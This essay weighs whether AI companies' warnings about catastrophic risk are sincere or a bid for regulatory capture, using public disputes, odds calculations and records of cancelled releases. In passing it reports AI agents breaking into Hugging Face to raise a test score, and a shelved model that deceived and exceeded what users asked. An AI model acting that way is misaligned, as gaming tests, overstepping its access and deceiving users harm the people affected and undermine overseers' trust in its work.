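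Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, replied that his own case did not fit. He had left Google that May to speak freely about the threat to human existence. Ng answered that he had not alleged a conspiracy and knew Hinton was sincere, but thought such warnings did more harm than good. Hinton's departure is good evidence that his own warnings were not commercially motivated, although he also gave his age, 75, as a reason for leaving. It provides little evidence about the motives of the companies' lobbyists, who were Ng's main target.

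In the same week, Yann LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Demis Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments, and that discussions about much more capable systems had to begin early. LeCun wrote that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with whom he shared the Turing Award, were giving "ammunition" to the lobbyists, but he did not accuse them of greed. That puts them in the position of Yandle's sincere Baptists. Meta, LeCun's employer at the time, stood to lose from any restriction on open models.

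### Sacks against Anthropic

In October 2025, Jack Clark of Anthropic described AI as a "mysterious creature" in an essay and said he was afraid of it. David Sacks, a White House official, responded by accusing Anthropic of using fear to achieve regulatory capture. He also blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack perplexing because Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects. Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic had supported SB 53 partly because it exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them "makes no sense for us".

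The exemption is a better argument than the point about customers, as the worked example of fixed costs showed. A rule on frontier models would not exclude most of the start-ups that buy access to Claude. If it removed a competing developer, those start-ups would have fewer alternatives and Anthropic could charge them more.

Sacks, who co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures, had commercial interests of his own. In November 2025 the *New York Times* reported that he still held stakes in more than 400 companies with ties to AI. He disputed the report's suggestion that he benefited from his government role.

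The argument resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left his White House post. On a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said several people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. According to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026), Sacks called this hubristic and repeated that Anthropic wanted rules only it could easily obey. An Anthropic spokeswoman called Baker's story "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not denied it himself.

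Baker's story is the closest any of these accusers has come to testimony, but it is second-hand and Anthropic denies it. Even if Amodei did say it, the remark would show enormous confidence in his company but wouldn't explain why he wants regulation.

Amodei answered the wider charge by writing that Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors", and that it favoured leaving room for open-weight models. He also thought that AI's need for computing power tends to concentrate economic power with or without regulation. Sacks replied that an AI agency would become "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, with long queues of models waiting for approval. His objection is about the effects of regulation, so it could be right even if Amodei is sincere.

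Baker also complained that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI, feeding opposition to data centres and making business harder for the whole industry. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the warnings are a clever commercial strategy. Both could be true if Anthropic gained more from regulation than it lost from public hostility, but nobody has tried to show that it does. Baker has money at stake too. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, lists his firm, Atreides Management, among the investors in an $875 million funding round for a maker of AI hardware.

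### The charges of September 2026

Sacks took a different line when Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown, telling them to go ahead. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he said they could avoid superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, simply by agreeing among themselves not to create it. He objected to their asking for something in return. He told them to stop pretending that they needed an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel", and to stop seeking an approval process that would replace product liability. CNBC quoted him telling the companies to stop pretending that their motivation was "purely altruistic".

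This version is harder to answer than the one from 2025, because the companies could do what is demanded without a law, and doing it would cost them money. Critics had said much the same in July about the statement in which employees of the leading developers asked Washington for help in pacing AI. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objection that the industry wanted the government to stop work that the industry could in theory stop itself. Fear of being overtaken explains why the companies want a joint slowdown, but it doesn't explain why none of them could slow down a little alone.

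Both companies soon partly met the challenge. By the end of November, each had delayed or cancelled a model, although there was no waiver or new law.

Constantin reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, warned of a "coordinated campaign" of fearmongering. The companies had coordinated, since their executives were discussing a joint standards body. But people who share a fear also coordinate, so this doesn't show whether their alarm was honest or part of a campaign. Amodei had already answered the charge of fearmongering in August, when he attributed the public's dislike of AI to "a crisis of trust" that no marketing could repair.

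Michael, who led the Pentagon's side of its talks with Anthropic, speaks for a large customer that had fallen out with the company. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic in early 2026 because the company would not lift its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The refusal put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk. It shows that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for a principle, though this principle concerned what governments do with AI, not whether AI might escape control.

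### Warnings that came before the companies

Warnings about AI are much older than the AI market, which suggests that they did not begin as a way to protect market share. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing said in a lecture that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage.

The executives' own warnings also came early. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and a few days later he called for governments to regulate it. He did not yet have an AI company, but that May he proposed one to Elon Musk in a private email that became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman wrote that humanity would almost certainly build AI anyway, that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first, and that the new laboratory would "aggressively support all regulation".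 Since he had no public audience to impress, the email is good evidence that he once sincerely supported regulation. It also shows that he wanted to beat Google from the start.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. The paper he cites, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, deals with accidents, such as a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so learns to cover the mess up. The paper does not predict a catastrophe, but the accidents it describes resemble what went wrong in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to raise their test score.

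Altman may have feared AI in 2015 and noticed in 2023 that licences would also help OpenAI. So these records are strong evidence against the idea that the companies invented the danger, but much weaker evidence that they didn't learn to profit from it.

### Warnings from people with less to gain

Many of the people who warn of catastrophe have no AI company to protect. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, has called for strict regulation since 2023 and has set up a non-profit laboratory for safety research. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, 38 to 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Few of these researchers would profit from a law that protected OpenAI. However, only about 15 per cent of those invited took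 part, and researchers are not necessarily good forecasters.

Safety researchers and professors who give warnings do have some stake in them. Researchers need grants, and a professor who predicts disaster gets more invitations than one who doesn't. But these interests are different from an interest in keeping competitors such as Mistral out of the market.

Some employees have been willing to lose money in order to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition and he kept the shares. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and said that AI laboratories were "gambling with our lives".

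A resignation is better evidence about the employee than about the employer. Coxon's fear is plainly sincere, and his description of both companies as irresponsible did not help them sell themselves as the safe choice. His accusation also weakens the executives' case, because people who believed their own warnings might be expected to act more cautiously than he says the executives do.

### Why a costly act tells more than a warning

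Suppose an observer starts with odds of 1 to 1 that a company is sincere rather than strategic, meaning that it warns mainly for commercial advantage. For each new piece of evidence, the observer multiplies the odds by the probability of seeing that evidence if the company is sincere, divided by the probability of seeing it if the company is strategic. The percentages here are invented for illustration.

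| What the company does | Chance if sincere | Chance if strategic | Odds of sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns the public | 90% | 90% | 1 to 1 |
| Cancels a release over safety | 40% | 10% | 4 to 1 |
| Cancels a release for any reason | 52% | 28% | About 1.9 to 1 |

A sincere company and one seeking commercial advantage would both issue safety warnings, so a warning doesn't change the odds that a company is sincere. Cancelling a release over safety is better evidence. If the odds start even and a sincere company is four times as likely as the other kind to cancel, a cancellation raises the chance that the company is sincere from 50 to 80 per cent.

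The last row allows for other causes of cancellation. A model may be unreliable or too expensive to run, and the company may prefer to blame safety. Suppose either kind of company has a 20 per cent chance of cancelling for such reasons when safety would not have stopped it. The sincere company's total chance of cancelling then rises from 40 to 52 per cent, and the strategic company's from 10 to 28 per cent. An outsider who can't tell why a company cancelled should then put the odds that it is sincere at only about 1.9 to 1, or 65 per cent.

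The result also depends on the observer's starting odds. Someone who began at 4 to 1 against sincerity would reach only even odds after the cancellation in the second row. If several acts had the same cause, such as a public scandal, an observer cannot simply multiply their effects.

### What the companies gave up

OpenAI's cancelled model comes closest to this example. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain had signed the employees' statement in July. OpenAI had also paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

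A company that cared only about profit might have done the same. Businesses don't want a model that lies to them and exceeds its instructions, and another accident so soon after Hugging Face could have been ruinous. OpenAI also ended up losing only some weeks of sales, though in a fast-moving market, and remained among the leading developers. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation, and the company presented GPT-6.2 Astra as its new frontier model.

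Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that no private company should be the one to make it. This argument for regulation doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

The postponed share offering is weaker evidence. Altman said on 11 September that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an ill-advised moment to sell shares to the public. His reasoning makes sense, since he wanted OpenAI to be free to take decisions that were "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders", which public investors might resist. But the *New York Times* had already reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards a delay (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). A main consideration then was the share offering of Musk's company SpaceX, whose price had jumped and then tumbled, and the war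 with Iran had unsettled markets. A company whose warnings were strategic would probably have waited too, so the delay barely changes the odds that OpenAI's warnings are sincere.

Anthropic's main sacrifice came later. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It did so mainly to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He argued that six weeks is a long time when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (reported in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research to build better ones.

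Outsiders can't easily check the delay, because only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have started. If the account is accurate, though, the delay is better evidence of sincerity than a request for a joint slowdown, because it held back only Anthropic and left its competitors free to use the time.

### The evidence for a commercial motive

In its September 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, less than two weeks after raising $30 billion from investors, it dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that Anthropic stopping while others raced ahead would not help anyone.

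Kaplan could have given the same reason in 2023. The promise required little of Anthropic then, when no model was close to triggering it, and the company gave it up as the models became more capable. A strategic company would behave this way, but so might a sincere one that had come to believe it could do more good by staying in front. Either way, outsiders have less reason to rely on Anthropic's next promise. The November delay suggests the company is still sometimes willing to slow down, though nothing obliges it to do so again.

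Anthropic's share offering in November is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Altman had called it a bad time to go public, and Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) observed in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* that this put pressure on Amodei, who had just called for a slowdown. Anthropic went ahead, with a base offering of about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). The timing was good for publicity, since two months of headlines had described Anthropic's models as among the most powerful and dangerous in the world. But the same headlines could have made investors fear lawsuits and strict laws.

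Companies have long known that danger attracts attention, and withholding a model can be a cheap form of advertising. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei and Clark then worked, withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, because people might misuse it. Newspapers around the world described it as too dangerous to release. OpenAI published the whole model nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A cancellation is more convincing when it costs the company sales and reveals a fault in the product, as with Astra.

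Amodei's own account makes the motives even harder to separate. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic attracts staff and customers with responsible practices and competitors then copy them. He writes that many recruits joined because of a particular safety practice, and that the strategy works better if Anthropic is the leading company. On this theory, a reputation for safety helps the business, and the business's success helps safety. The theory may be true, but it also lets the company describe almost any profitable decision as part of its mission. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for that mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, partly agrees. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he credits the company with good actions "at substantial cost" and calls others deeply disappointing.

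One of those disappointments was a draft federal bill by Anthropic that leaked in the autumn. Mowshowitz thought it would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. By the end of November, perhaps in response to critics, Amodei was saying that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. The draft doesn't fit well with the idea that Anthropic wants the heaviest possible rules, or with a simple concern for safety.

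### Did companies keep their voluntary promises?

People who sincerely fear a technology should take precautions before a law requires them to. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting the weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them.

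The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

These figures measure only what companies disclosed by the end of 2024. A company got no credit for precautions it kept secret, and it may have good reason not to tell thieves how it guards its weights. The eleven companies that scored zero also include some, such as Adobe and Salesforce, that are not known mainly for training frontier models, and Meta, which was publishing the weights of its best-known models. The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, must have averaged about 54 per cent for the overall average to be 17 per cent.

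The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each with at least 60 per cent, so the companies that warned most did not do worse than the rest. This counts against the idea that their warnings were empty. But large companies can afford to publish more reports, and even the highest scorers left gaps on a subject they described as vital. Wang and colleagues partly blame the commitments themselves, which were vague and included no way to check whether companies kept them.

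### Motive and truth

The record fits mixed motives better than pure fear or pure calculation. In his 2015 email, Altman supported regulation and also wanted to get ahead of Google. In private notes from 2017, which also came out in Musk's lawsuit, his co-founder Greg Brockman asked what would take him to $1 billion. People can want to be rich and also fear what they are building. Even an honest executive may find it easier to believe in a danger when the proposed remedy would benefit the company.

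None of this settles whether AI is dangerous. Suppose an observer puts the chance that a new model could help someone carry out a disastrous cyberattack at 10 per cent, based on outside tests. The developer then announces that the danger is real. If the observer learns that the developer would have said so whether or not it was true, the announcement is no evidence either way, and the estimate stays at 10 per cent rather than falling to zero. To lower it, the observer would need evidence about the model, such as a test in which it failed to break into anything.

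The accusation of bad faith is therefore most useful as a demand for better evidence. When Sacks challenged the companies in September, he also questioned the independence of METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. This was a fair question because an evaluator that depends on a developer for money or access may judge its models too leniently, or may share its interest in making them look formidable. The remedy is for others to repeat the tests, with access that the developer can't withdraw and the right to publish their results.

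Some of the evidence already comes from outside the companies that profit from it. Hugging Face, for example, suffered the break-in by OpenAI's agents, which would have happened whatever Altman hoped to gain by talking about it.
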